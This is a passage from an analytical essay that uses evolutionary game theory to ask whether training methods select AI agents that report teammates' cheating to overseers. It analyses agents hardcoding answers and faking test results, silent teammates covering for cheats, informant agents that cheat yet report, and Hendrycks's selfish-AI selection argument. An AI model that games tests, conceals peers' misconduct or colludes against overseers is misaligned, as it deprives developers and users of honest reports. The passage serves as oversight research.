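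A cooperator in this model pays c to give another member b. If n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m.

The benefit has to be more than 1.2 times the cost with fifty groups of up to ten members, and more than 6 times the cost with ten groups of up to fifty, although the maximum population is the same. In the worked example, the reporter gives its nine teammates 4.5 in total at a net loss of 0.5. This is a ratio of 9, which would meet either condition if the rest of the model applied.

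The condition assumes that selection is weak, so the game changes an individual's rate of reproduction only slightly, and that groups rarely split. Between splits, a mixed group usually becomes all cooperators or all defectors, largely by chance, and r stays close to 1, which is why the required ratio can be so low. Rare splitting helps here, although Frank's point about timing suggests that it should hurt, because under weak selection a long wait between splits mainly allows groups to become uniform by chance. If selection were strong, defectors would have time to take over every mixed group during the same wait.

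Population-based training replaces the bottom 20% of agents with copies from the top 20%, but selection on reporting could still be weak if differences in programming skill affect an agent's rank far more than losing three tool calls does. An experimenter would have to measure how much reporting changes an agent's chance of being copied before using the formula.

In this model, "favours" means only that the descendants of a single cooperator are more likely to take over the population than those of a single newcomer whose behaviour doesn't affect its fitness. In a population of 500, the chance for that neutral newcomer is 1 in 500, so a favoured newcomer may still fail almost every time.

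### Selecting hens by the cage

A breeding programme offers evidence that copying whole groups can change social behaviour quickly. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorn hens established in 1982. Each family of hens sharing a father lived in one nine-bird cage, and Muir selected or rejected the whole cage. Housing families together raised relatedness within cages, and selecting whole cages meant a hen gained nothing by outdoing her cagemates.

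Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and most of the improvement had come by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, partly because the hens lived longer and partly because their rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days.

Muir also kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where mortality was 9.1% in the sixth generation. By then, selected hens living with eight others were about as safe as unselected hens living alone. The comparison doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages by that point, so some of the fall in mortality could have had other causes. But the fall was so large and fast that selection probably explains much of it.

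No hen reported another to an overseer, and the experiment didn't establish that hens lost anything by behaving better. A hen that stops injuring its cagemates is more like an agent that refuses to cheat than one that reports cheating. The programme does show that a breeder can improve a group's behaviour without knowing which individuals are responsible. That would be useful to a developer who can score a team's output but can't tell which agent reported what.

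### Is this group selection or kin selection?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether selection between groups is a separate process or another description of kin selection, in which altruism spreads because it helps others that carry the same trait. The rule for reporters fits both descriptions, because one can read r as the fraction of variation that lies between teams or as the correlation between teammates' dispositions.

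Frank argues that this makes the two theories exactly equivalent for populations divided into groups. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* agrees about modern forms of group selection, but criticises an older argument, still used in microbiology, that cooperation evolves simply because cooperative groups do better. That argument leaves out the loss within groups. It fails in the worked example with five reporters in each team, where reporters decline although they help their teams exactly as much as before.

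Others accept the mathematics but deny that it settles the question. *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory* (2018) presents the view that two formally equivalent descriptions may not explain the cause of a change equally well. Traulsen and Nowak also disputed that kin selection was an appropriate interpretation of their model. They have a reasonable case when groups actually split and disappear, because the splitting helps produce the result.

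A more basic criticism concerns the Price equation itself. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the advice that a football team should always score one more goal than its opponent, which is true but doesn't help the team win. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield complained that people who use it can wrongly think they have built a model. Frank replies that he had called the equation a tautology himself years earlier, and that rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form can reveal connections that were hard to see. Both sides are right about reporting agents. The equation can't provide values for B, c or r, and a developer who guesses them learns nothing about whether reporting will spread. But it does show which quantities to measure and why a benefit to the team may not be enough to make that happen.

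Whether we call the process group selection or kin selection makes little difference to predicting what happens to reporters. Two researchers who agree on how the developer forms teams and copies agents, and on how each report affects everyone's score, will predict the same change. The choice matters more for deciding what to measure. If a developer deletes and copies entire teams, it makes sense to compare teams. Frank prefers kin selection for more complicated cases, where individuals interact with different partners for different purposes. For example, an agent might write code with one team, have its work reviewed by another and compete against a third to be copied. It would then be easier to track how often the agent's reports help other reporters than to decide which team is its group.

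The word "kin" can also mislead because, as Frank stresses, relatedness in this theory depends on patterns of variation, and shared ancestry matters only so far as it produces them. Ten copies of one model share as much ancestry as agents can, but if every team in the population consists of copies of that model with the same prompt, selection has no variation to act on. If half of the agents receive a prompt that encourages reporting, and the developer spreads those agents evenly across the teams, r is 0 even though all the agents have identical weights. Putting the agents with that prompt together in their own teams would raise r to 1 without changing any weights.

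## What happens when each agent can leave reporting to the others?

If all ten members of a coding team notice the same hardcoded answer, one report to the developer is often enough. The other nine reports would use up tool calls and add almost nothing. The worked example with two teams gave every report the same value, so it left this problem out. When one report provides most of the benefit, each agent does best if a teammate reports and it saves its own tool calls. But if all ten rely on a teammate to report, the developer gets no report.

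### Honest agents that stay silent

Second-order free-riding means benefiting from the order that others maintain by reporting or sanctioning, without doing either oneself. An agent that hardcodes an answer is an ordinary free rider, because it takes credit for work it hasn't done. A second-order free rider may write honest code and still benefit when a teammate exposes the fake result, because it then avoids building on that result, but it uses none of its own calls to report.

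Penalties that stop agents from cheating don't stop them from leaving reporting to others. Suppose the overseer penalises exposed cheats so heavily that honest agents outscore them. Reporting lowers an agent's score, so honest agents that stay silent still outscore honest reporters and gradually replace them. The overseer then learns of fewer cheats, and cheating becomes advantageous again. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes the same sequence in models of punishment, where cooperators that don't punish displace those that do and leave the group open to free riders.

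An overseer could also penalise silence, but then some agent has to use calls to report the silent ones, and the others can leave that job to it too. Silence is also harder to prove than cheating, because a hardcoded answer stays in the code but a silent agent may never have seen it, like the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that submitted their work without opening the team chat.

### The volunteer's dilemma

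*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure. Each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay a cost c. If at least one pays, every player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c; otherwise, nobody receives anything. A player's best choice depends on the others, since a player should pay if nobody else will and should otherwise not pay.

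The game has only one equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy, as *Let George Do It* explains, and in it each volunteers with some probability. To find that probability for reporting, let q be the chance that an agent stays silent. A reporter gets b − c for certain. A silent agent gets b unless all n − 1 teammates stay silent too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two amounts are equal, which gives q^(n−1) = c/b. Each agent therefore reports with probability

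1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)),

and the chance that nobody reports is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If a report costs a fifth of what it brings each agent, the results are as follows.

| Agents who see the misconduct | Chance that each one reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |

Adding witnesses makes it less likely that anyone reports, because each witness relies more on the others. The team also wastes effort, since with ten agents, two or more report about half the time when one report would be enough. If c is 1 and b is 5, each agent's expected payoff is 4, the same as if it always reported. If the team appointed one member to report, the average payoff would be 4.9 per agent.

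Selection can produce the same mixture. If a developer forms teams at random and ranks all agents on one list, a rare reporter does well, because without it nobody on its team would report. Reporters therefore spread until the chance that a given agent reports is about 16% in teams of ten. This requires b to be larger than c for the reporter itself. In the worked example, each report gained the reporter only 0.5 and lost it 1, so silence was better even when nobody else reported. The volunteer's dilemma fits misconduct that would badly damage each agent's own work, such as a fake result that the whole team is about to build on. It doesn't apply if the developer copies the best agent from each team, since all teammates receive the same b and only reporters lose c.

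Selection between teams raises the reporting rate. Suppose each team consists of ten copies of one agent, teams differ in how often their members report, and the developer copies whole teams based on their total score. With the same costs, members of the winning teams each report about 35% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports falls from 17% to 1.3%. Some failures remain because the members still can't agree on who will report.

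People don't follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not steadily fall as groups grew. Language models may also depart from the formula because it assumes that agents choose independently. Ten copies of one model that read the same evidence under the same prompt may tend to make the same choice, which would make it more likely that none of them reports, at any given average rate of reporting.

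### Why punishers lose less as misconduct becomes rare

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) gives the best-known group-selection answer to second-order free-riding. It seeks to explain why people punish noncooperators even in one-off encounters. Its model has three types. Defectors contribute nothing to a shared good, contributors give up some of their own score to produce it, and punishers contribute and also give up score to reduce the score of every defector in their group. The contributors are the second-order free riders.

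In the main simulations, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2. Punishers lose up to another 0.2, in proportion to the share of defectors in their group, and defectors lose up to 0.8, in proportion to the share of punishers. When more than a quarter of a group punishes, defectors lose more than the 0.2 they save by not contributing.

The simulations begin with 128 groups, one made up entirely of punishers and the rest of defectors. Individuals tend to imitate higher scorers, usually in their own group but 1% of the time in another, which mixes the groups as migration would. Groups also occasionally compete. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a copy of it replaces the loser.

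These contests sustained cooperation only in quite small groups when there were no punishers, but in much larger groups when there were. Cooperation did better with more frequent contests and worse with more mixing between groups, as the theory of relatedness would predict.

Boyd and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what each type loses. A contributor scores 0.2 less than an unpunished defector in the same group, however many others contribute. A punisher scores less than a contributor by 0.2 times the share of defectors. That gap is 0.1 when half the group defects and 0.004 when 2% does. Once punishers have made defection rare, selection within groups barely works against them, so even weak selection between groups can preserve them.

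This argument carries over to reporters only in part, because a reporter may have to look for misconduct before it can report any. Suppose that reading teammates' code takes one tool call per job and that reporting a cheat takes three more. If half of all jobs involve a cheat, a reporter spends 2.5 more calls per job than a silent agent. If 2% do, it spends 1.06 more, and if nobody ever cheats, it still spends one more on monitoring. Boyd and colleagues tried a similar change in which punishing reduced a punisher's payoff by the same amount however many defectors there were, and punishment then no longer helped to sustain cooperation.

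Monitoring takes little extra effort if agents have to read one another's work anyway. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, most of the models read the cheating teammate's messages without being told to check up on it. The argument by Boyd and colleagues therefore applies better to teams that build on shared code than to teams whose members work on separate files.

When monitoring is free, the share of reporters can again drift while nobody cheats. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) describes the same drift among punishers after defectors die out. Reporters fare worse when monitoring lowers their fitness, because selection then removes them while nobody cheats.

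Reporting can deter cheating with fewer participants than direct punishment. In Boyd and colleagues' model, each punisher imposes a small part of the penalty, so a quarter of the group has to take part. If an overseer imposes the full penalty whenever it receives a credible report, one reliable reporter in a team of ten could be enough. A second reporter would then be redundant, and it would gain nothing for itself by continuing to bear the burden of reporting.

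Sanctions can also weaken selection between groups. *Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection* models individuals who inherit how much they care about others and then choose their actions rationally. One player can harm a second, who can then harm the first in return. This threat is credible only if the second player is selfish, because an altruist is unwilling to carry it out. Selfish players therefore treat one another better when punishment is available, and fewer altruists survive at equilibrium. The result depends on altruists refusing to punish, but something similar could happen with reporting. If agents cheat less merely because they expect a report, teams without reporters may perform nearly as well as teams with them, which would make selection between teams weak.

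### Punishment that pays for itself

Krasnow and colleagues argue that punishment can evolve without selection between groups if it changes the behaviour of those punished. In their simulations, an agent loses 1 unit of payoff by cooperating, and every group member gains between 0.2 and 1. An agent that punishes a free rider loses 1 unit and the target loses 0.9, so a punisher can't get ahead simply by damaging its rivals.

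Each agent inherits a probability of cooperating by default and a separate probability of punishing each free rider it meets. A punished agent remembers who punished it and cooperates whenever that punisher is in its group. After each generation, the program chooses parents from the whole population according to their scores and distributes their offspring at random, so successful groups do not reproduce as groups.

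In one typical run with groups of five, the probability of punishing rose from 10% to about 20%. At that rate, a free rider had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of its four companions. Agents came to cooperate by default about 90% of the time. In a repeat of the run with agents that could not remember who had punished them, punishment fell almost to zero and default cooperation stayed at 2% to 3%.

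Larger groups evolved less willingness to punish, but cooperation stayed high. In groups of 20, with a benefit of 0.8 per member, agents punished only about 10% of free riders and still cooperated at least 90% of the time. Like players in the volunteer's dilemma, each acted only occasionally, which spread the work across the group. In earlier models, every punisher had to punish every offence, which wasted most of the effort in large groups.

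The probabilities of cooperating and punishing could evolve separately, so an agent could cooperate but leave the punishing to others (second-order free-riding). Punishers survived because punishing, although it reduced an agent's payoff at the time, induced enough cooperation to leave the agent better off over its lifetime.

A report would benefit the reporter in the same way only if the reported agent stayed on, knew who had reported it and behaved better when they next worked together. If the overseer removes the cheat or keeps the reporter's name secret, the reporter loses this benefit, although secrecy would protect it from retaliation. An agent that starts every job with an empty memory resembles the control condition in which punishment died out. Copying makes this harder, because the cheat's successor would have to inherit what the cheat had learned about the reporter and apply it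 to the reporter's successor. The mechanism is more promising within one long project, where a teammate that corrects its code early can save the reporter work later.

### Acting together or paying in advance

A reporter might also wait for support before committing itself. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modelled punishers that first give up some payoff to signal their willingness, then punish only if enough others signal too. A rare punisher loses the payoff it gave up to signal but avoids punishing with too little support to succeed. Acting together also reduces the total loss from punishing. Four punishers each lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so together they lose a quarter as much.

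In groups of 18 formed at random, a population without punishers was stable, as long as punishers did not punish when alone. For many settings, a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers was also stable, but punishers had to be fairly common before selection favored them. When relatedness (r) within groups was 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, and cooperation was worth four times its cost, punishers could spread even when rare if each needed no more than three others to join in punishing. This threshold of four punishers secured about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could achieve. When cooperation was worth only twice its cost, punishers could not spread when rare, even at this level of relatedness.

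This arrangement survives second-order free riders, which cooperate when enough others signal but never punish. When Boyd, Gintis and Bowles added such agents, the free riders replaced the nonpunishers, while the frequency of punishers hardly changed. In a group with exactly enough punishers to sustain cooperation, a punisher that quits ends cooperation for everyone, including itself. This loss balances the advantage of quitting in other groups.

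AI agents could copy this by saying they will back a report if three others do, and then sending it jointly. A joint report might be more convincing, would leave no single agent exposed to retaliation, and could divide the work of collecting evidence. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) studies a version of Diekmann's game in which the cost of volunteering falls exponentially as more people volunteer. But if the overseer would act on one report anyway, waiting for three partners delays the report. Agents that announce their willingness in the team chat also alert the cheating agent.

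In pooled punishment, agents pay into a common fund instead of punishing individually. In a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, participants could pay into such a fund before they knew whether anyone would free-ride. This makes second-order free riders, who don't pay into the fund, easier to find because they can be identified even when nobody has misbehaved. As with monitoring, the drawback is that members keep paying when there is nothing to punish. *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* lists pooled and coordinated punishment among several proposed solutions, but still calls the evolution of altruistic punishment an open problem.

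A developer could take two of each agent's twenty tool calls and give them to a reviewer that handles reporting. Agents could then no longer save calls by leaving reporting to others. But the reviewer would report because that is its job, and the other agents would need no disposition to report.

### Models of whistleblowing itself

The models of punishment above concern sanctions, which work without an overseer. Models of reporting are scarcer. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a computer security paper, concluded from its review that no formal model of whistleblowing existed, and proposed a game to model it. A few models include people who report, but most of them don't model how reporting evolves.

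In *Modelling the Impact of Organization Structure and Whistle-Blowers on Intra-Organizational Corruption Contagion*, Nekovee and Pinto (2017) simulated corruption spreading through organisations of about 1,000 people. Corrupt members try to corrupt the people directly above and below them in the hierarchy. If they approach a whistle-blower, the organisation immediately replaces them with innocent members. Whistle-blowers made little difference when they were fewer than 5% of the workforce. When each attempt at corruption had a 60% chance of success, corruption fell sharply once whistle-blowers made up about 25% of the workforce.

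These figures qualify the idea that one report is enough. Whistle-blowers catch only the corrupt people who approach them, so a large organisation needs them in many places. But the model does not test whether whistle-blowers would survive selection, because Nekovee and Pinto assigned the role at random and held it fixed. Their whistle-blowers also report at no cost and always succeed.

Sometimes one report achieves nothing even locally, because the overseer won't act until others confirm it. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. A member of staff reports a violation, colleagues decide whether to support the report, and managers accept it only if a large enough share of them do. For a wide range of cases, colleagues support a report only when the violation is more serious than

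θ* = [k + φH + (s*/(1 − s*))Δ]/B.

Here k is the effort of giving evidence, φH is the harm a witness can expect when investigators examine its own conduct, and s* is the share of colleagues whose support managers require. Δ is what a colleague gains from staying out if managers reject the report, and B is the credit, per unit of seriousness, for supporting a report they accept. The weight on Δ is 0.25 if managers require 20% support and 4 if they require 80%, so colleagues will back only much more serious reports at the higher threshold.

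The term φH may matter for AI teams too, because agents that have themselves cheated, like many in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, run the same risk. Ercole also finds that protecting whistleblowers' jobs can increase the number of reports without increasing the share that managers accept. His players choose strategically and don't reproduce, so the model explains when people would stay silent but not how a disposition to report could evolve.

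*Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (He, Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) includes both costly reports and selection. Players on a grid belong to overlapping groups of five and draw income from common resources. Cooperators pay to replenish the resources and may also pay to report defectors to a central institution. The institution fines defectors with a probability that depends on the reports and on its own monitoring. Players then tend to copy neighbours with higher scores.

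When contributions were multiplied only threefold, cooperation collapsed without this system. With it, cooperators could take over the whole population, even when the institution relied on reports alone. They first shrank to a few compact clusters, which then expanded as their members reported defectors more often. When contributions were multiplied fifteenfold, cooperators earned plenty and reported less, so defectors survived.

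However, every cooperator followed the same reporting rule. It always reported when its income was too low to cover its contributions, and otherwise reported with a probability that rose as its income fell. A player could avoid reporting costs only by becoming a defector. The model therefore shows that cooperation can evolve when every cooperator bears the cost of reporting, but it excludes agents that cooperate without reporting, which would have an advantage over reporters.

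*Statistical physics of crime* (2014) describes an evolutionary game in which players can change strategy, so both offending and helping the authorities evolve. Paladins obey the law and help the authorities against criminals, apathetics obey the law but don't help, informants commit crimes but help, and villains commit crimes and don't help. In simulations, starting with enough informants could turn a society dominated by crime into one largely free of it. Informants were also critical to reducing crime in experiments with human players.

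An AI informant would hardcode its own answers and still report teammates that did the same. If the training score rewards hardcoding, such an agent could keep up with the cheats while honest reporters fell behind. Reporting might then survive in agents that a developer would not otherwise want to copy. Teams in the game don't compete to be copied, so it doesn't test whether selection between groups could preserve honest reporters instead.

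## Do current training methods select individuals or groups?

Silent agents have an advantage over reporters only if the training method compares the agents' individual scores. Some methods do this, while others use only the team's total. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a report in a team of ten agents lowers the reporter's score by 1 and raises every member's score, including the reporter's, by 0.5. The reporter's own score then changes by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while the team's total changes by 10 × 0.5 − 1 = +4. Training on individual scores therefore discourages reporting, and training on the total encourages it.

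| Method | What it copies or reinforces | Whose score decides | Effect of one report on that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training with individual scores | One agent's weights and settings | That agent's | −0.5 |
| Population-based training with team scores | A whole team, or a member picked at random | The team's total | +4 |
| Reinforcement learning with individual rewards | Each agent's own actions | That agent's | −0.5 |
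| Reinforcement learning with a collective reward | The actions of everyone on the team | The team's total | +4 |
| Selection in deployment | A model, or a product with its prompts and tools | Whatever users and developers judge by | Depends on whether they value the report |

These figures assume, as before, that the benefit of a report shows up in the score.

### Population-based training

The standard method judges each member of the population by its own score. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) criticises this as greedy, because it favours whatever scores best now and can lead to poor performance later in training. Greedy selection could also hurt reporters, because a reporter loses tool calls at once, but any drop in cheating it causes comes later, when the program may already have replaced the reporter.

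A single member of the population can control several agents on a team. If one member's weights run all ten agents on a team, its individual score is the team's score, and the ordinary algorithm selects between groups. If the developer fills each team with agents from ten different members and scores them separately, the same algorithm selects individuals. The kind of selection therefore depends on how the developer builds the teams. Scoring and copying mixed teams as wholes would require a change to the original design, because the developer would have to evaluate and replace each team's members together. Jaderberg and colleagues let each member train and copy on its own schedule, without a central process.

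*Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) uses a simple form of team scoring in a simulation of 1,024 agents, which have 20 genes each and are sorted into groups of four. To find a parent, the program first selects a group by its fitness and then picks one of its members at random, so an agent's genes help it only by helping its group. In one variant, the program picks a fit member of the chosen group whenever there is one. A similar change, picking the team's top scorer, would give silent agents back their advantage over reporters. The simulation doesn't test this, because none of its genes helps the group at its carrier's expense.

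*SwarmCoDe* (2026), a method for evolving robot swarm designs, scores each design mainly by the whole swarm's performance but penalises designs that contribute nothing positive. Under a similar rule, an agent would do well if it were the only one to report a cheat. An agent whose only contribution was to repeat that report could be penalised, which would discourage the redundant reports that waste effort in a volunteer's dilemma.

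### Reward assignment as relatedness

Reinforcement learning need not copy any agent. With individual rewards, the update reinforces each agent's actions according to that agent's own reward. This can train reporting away even when all ten agents run on the same weights. The update includes the 0.5 the reporter lost but not the 4.5 its teammates gained, so the shared weights become less likely to report, and all ten agents end up worse off. If a developer instead let teams of identical agents compete and copied the best teams, reporting would spread. The agents are equally closely related under both methods, but only team selection takes the teammates' gains into account.

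In the rule for reporters, rB > c, relatedness (r) determines how much of the total benefit (B) counts in the reporter's favour. In training, reward assignment determines this. Some robot designers already choose relatedness themselves. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) describes a framework that uses Hamilton's rule to decide whether one team should give a robot to another, weighing the receiving team's benefit against the giving team's cost. Because the robots have no ancestors, the designers set r as the ratio of the importance they assign to the teams' missions.

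OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a reward between the individual and the collective. Its five heroes, the characters that make up a team, ran on identical weights. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

R_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄,

where ρ_i is what hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average and R_i is the reward used in training. They call the weight τ "team spirit". At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own earnings, and at τ = 1 all five share equally. A hero that dies loses 1 point, for example. It bears the whole loss at τ = 0, but at τ = 1 each of the five heroes loses 0.2.

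In the ten-agent example, a report changes the reporter's own earnings by −0.5 and the team's average by 4/10 = 0.4. Its training reward therefore changes by

−0.5(1 − τ) + 0.4τ = 0.9τ − 0.5,

which is positive when τ is above about 0.56. Using the average instead of the total makes the benefit ten times smaller at τ = 1 but doesn't change its sign.

The same calculation for a team of any size n, with a total benefit B shared equally, shows that team spirit produces an effective relatedness of

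r = 1/(n − (n − 1)τ).

For ten agents, this is 0.1 at τ = 0, as for teams formed at random, and 1 at τ = 1, as for teams copied from a single founder. At the threshold it is 0.2, which equals c/B in the example. Raising τ therefore changes the incentive to report in the same way as building teams from closer relatives.

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1 because the aim was for the team to win. They started lower because individual rewards make it clearer to each hero which of its own actions worked. In small test runs, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. In a second full-scale run, they raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8, and the system matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1.

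In our example, a report would change the reporter's reward by −0.23 at τ = 0.3 and by +0.22 at τ = 0.8. The same schedule could therefore eliminate reporting before τ is high enough to reward it. Reinforcement can't strengthen an action that agents never try, so raising τ later might not bring reporting back. OpenAI Five doesn't show whether this would happen, since its heroes had no misconduct to report.

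### Mixed rewards for language models

Hybrid rewards, which combine several signals, are also common in research on teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classified the rewards in 51 works on such teams and related topics. Fifteen used a hybrid reward, ten a shared one and four a purely individual one. Zhang picked the works by hand, so these counts don't show how common each type of reward is in the field.

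In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), an agent loses 0.10 for leaving a teammate's answerable request pending, and the penalty counts against that agent alone. The system also deducts 0.05 for each turn an agent speaks, but this doesn't discourage speaking, because training compares several candidate responses for the same turn and all of them incur the deduction. A deduction like this also wouldn't discourage an agent from including a report in a message it had to write anyway. If reporting required three extra tool calls, they would count against it only if the candidates that didn't report avoided them.

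A developer can also reward each agent for what it adds to the team. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes M-GRPO, a method that estimates an agent's contribution by comparing results across teams with different members. In our example, the reporter would get credit for the 4 points its report added to the team's total, and its silent teammates would get none. A second report of the same cheat would add nothing, and the agent that made it would still lose 1 point.

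### When a whole team shares its weights

*Avalon-M1* is the clearest published case of training on a collective reward. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. They all run on the same weights, which the paper describes as functioning "like a gene pool", and the specialists differ only in their instructions, tools and experience on the job. Training uses a single reward for everything the agents write, based on how well the team did, and doesn't estimate what each agent contributed.

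In such a system, a reporter that loses 1 point doesn't leave fewer descendants than its teammates, because the next team runs on the same updated weights whichever agent scored best. A report that benefits the team also benefits those weights. The reporter's loss therefore doesn't harm its lineage, so reporting doesn't require altruism in the evolutionary sense. Even if the chief executive fired the reporter, the disposition to report would remain in the weights.

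Under a collective reward, the whole team shares any loss caused by reporting. Avalon-M1's teams work against a time limit, so the time one agent spends on a report can reduce what the team earns. Reporting to humans declined during Avalon-M1's training, which is another reason not to assume that a collective reward includes the benefit of reporting.

The benefit can also be hard to detect during training. A collective reward gives the same credit to the report, to the other agents' work and to the cheating that prompted the report. Over many jobs, teams that report should do better than teams that don't, and the difference should gradually strengthen reporting. But Zhang argues that the effect of any single decision gets harder to distinguish from noise as a team's record of actions grows. The effect of a report that takes up three of a team's 200 tool calls could easily be lost in that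 noise.

Evidence from robots that evolve while they work supports the view that shared lineage matters. The review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) finds that cooperation is easy to achieve when all the robots have nearly the same genome, whereas populations with several inherited types need very specific conditions to evolve. However, the difficulty is in evolving specialised roles, not in coping with cheats.

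### When different lineages share a team

The original problem returns when agents on the same team are judged by different scores. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes agent swarms in which a lead agent can create helpers that run on different underlying models. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has previewed Claw Groups, a feature that lets agents from different vendors work together.

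Suppose each vendor trains its model on the combined reward of that model's own instances, and one of those instances reports. If the model supplies k of the ten agents, its combined reward changes by 0.5k − 1. This is negative for one agent, zero for two and positive for three or more. A vendor with one agent on the team would therefore train it to stay silent, while a model with five agents would gain 1.5 in combined reward from the report.

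Even that may not be enough if a second model supplies the other five agents and never reports. The second model gains 2.5 from the same report, and a customer who keeps the better-scoring model will choose the one that never reports. The same can happen when a developer tunes copies of one model separately for different roles and ranks them against one another.

This problem arises when the developers train the models on separate scores, or when someone compares the models and keeps only one. Different weights alone don't cause it. If one developer trains both models on the team's total reward, a report is worth +4 to each of them.

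### What the laboratories disclose

According to Zhang's survey, which covers material up to May 2026, Moonshot has published the clearest account of a commercial system. It trains the lead agent of Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 helpers, by rewarding it for performance, working in parallel and finishing subtasks. *Avalon-M1* adds that Moonshot kept the helpers' weights frozen because it was hard to tell which agent deserved credit and training became unstable. Frozen helpers can't learn whether to report other agents, but the lead agent could still learn whether to create a helper that checks the others' work. Moonshot has not disclosed enough about its data and training method for others to reproduce the system.

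*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a reward for agent teams that combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for slow work. The penalty depends on the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. A report would therefore add nothing to the penalty if no other agent was waiting for the reporting agent, but it could increase the penalty if it delayed the rest of the team. The bonus is for communication between agents, so it could encourage them to warn each other without encouraging them to report to an overseer.

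OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less. Zhang found that their public material describes how agents work together in the companies' coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but not whether reinforcement learning trains them to do so. So outsiders can't tell whether these agents learn from individual rewards, a collective reward or neither.

### Selection by developers and users

After training, developers and customers decide which systems to keep. Zhang notes that Codex is deployed as a harness, which combines the model with its tools, prompts and the program that runs them. A customer who switches products replaces all of these at once, along with any disposition to report. Since customers mostly see the team's finished work, their choice resembles selection between groups. Customers who assemble teams of agents from several vendors and drop the slowest or most expensive one select individuals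 instead.

It is unclear whether customers' choices would favor or discourage reporting. A customer who needs working software benefits when an agent reports that a teammate faked a test result. But the report also makes the product look less successful than a rival product whose agents cheat and keep quiet, and a customer who can't check the code may prefer the rival.

### Will selection make AIs altruistic towards humans?

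Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection of this kind will tend to produce selfish AIs. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, or that of its kin, at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarise the predicted result as instinctive drives to preserve oneself, dominate and accumulate resources.

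Hendrycks concludes that neither kin selection nor group selection will protect people. He argues that AIs share too little information with humans for kin selection to favour helping humans, and points to how people treat animals on factory farms. He expects group selection to fail because AIs will treat other AIs as their group and exclude humans.

Peer-reporting is a hard case for this argument, because a reporter exposes another AI for the benefit of an overseer who is often human. If AIs favoured their own kind, they would stay silent. Yet one of Hendrycks's remedies is a "Leviathan", a collective of agents that stops others from behaving selfishly at society's expense, and it would probably need agents willing to expose their peers.

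One reply is that Hendrycks underrates group selection. Groups of altruists can succeed if they keep selfish agents out, and AIs might do this better than animals because they could inspect one another's source code. An AI that creates helpers also has reason to give them its own goals, so fewer selfish agents would arise within the group.

The point about helpers is correct within limits, since exact copies keep a team uniform until further training or new prompts change them. The point about source code is weaker, because a language model's dispositions depend on its weights and prompts, and no one can yet reliably tell from the weights whether it will report a peer. A developer could instead test the agents and group them by the results, so the agents would not need to recognise one another.

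But even strong group selection among AIs wouldn't address Hendrycks's main concern. Agents that make sacrifices for one another may still harm people, and a team can be altruistic towards its members while covering up their cheating.

The more serious weakness in his argument is that selection can favour AIs that help humans even though the two aren't related. People currently decide which systems to train, copy and buy. If they copy teams whose work passes inspection, AIs that help people will be copied more. Such an AI could care about people without being altruistic in the evolutionary sense, just as a parent's care for a child can be sincere and still spread the parent's genes.

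Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, criticized Hendrycks for offering no formal model, although evolutionary biology has many. The criticism is fair, because even the simple arithmetic above shows that the same report can be worth −0.5 or +4 depending on which score a developer uses, so selfishness doesn't follow from selection alone.

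Hendrycks can answer that developers will not keep this control, because competition has already pushed them to hand more and more decisions to automated learning. People also can't select for honesty they can't observe, and a team that hides its cheating well may look as good as one that doesn't cheat. His conclusion is therefore more convincing for agents that are copied based on automated scores alone than for teams whose work people check first.

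## Have costly dispositions evolved in reinforcement-learning simulations?

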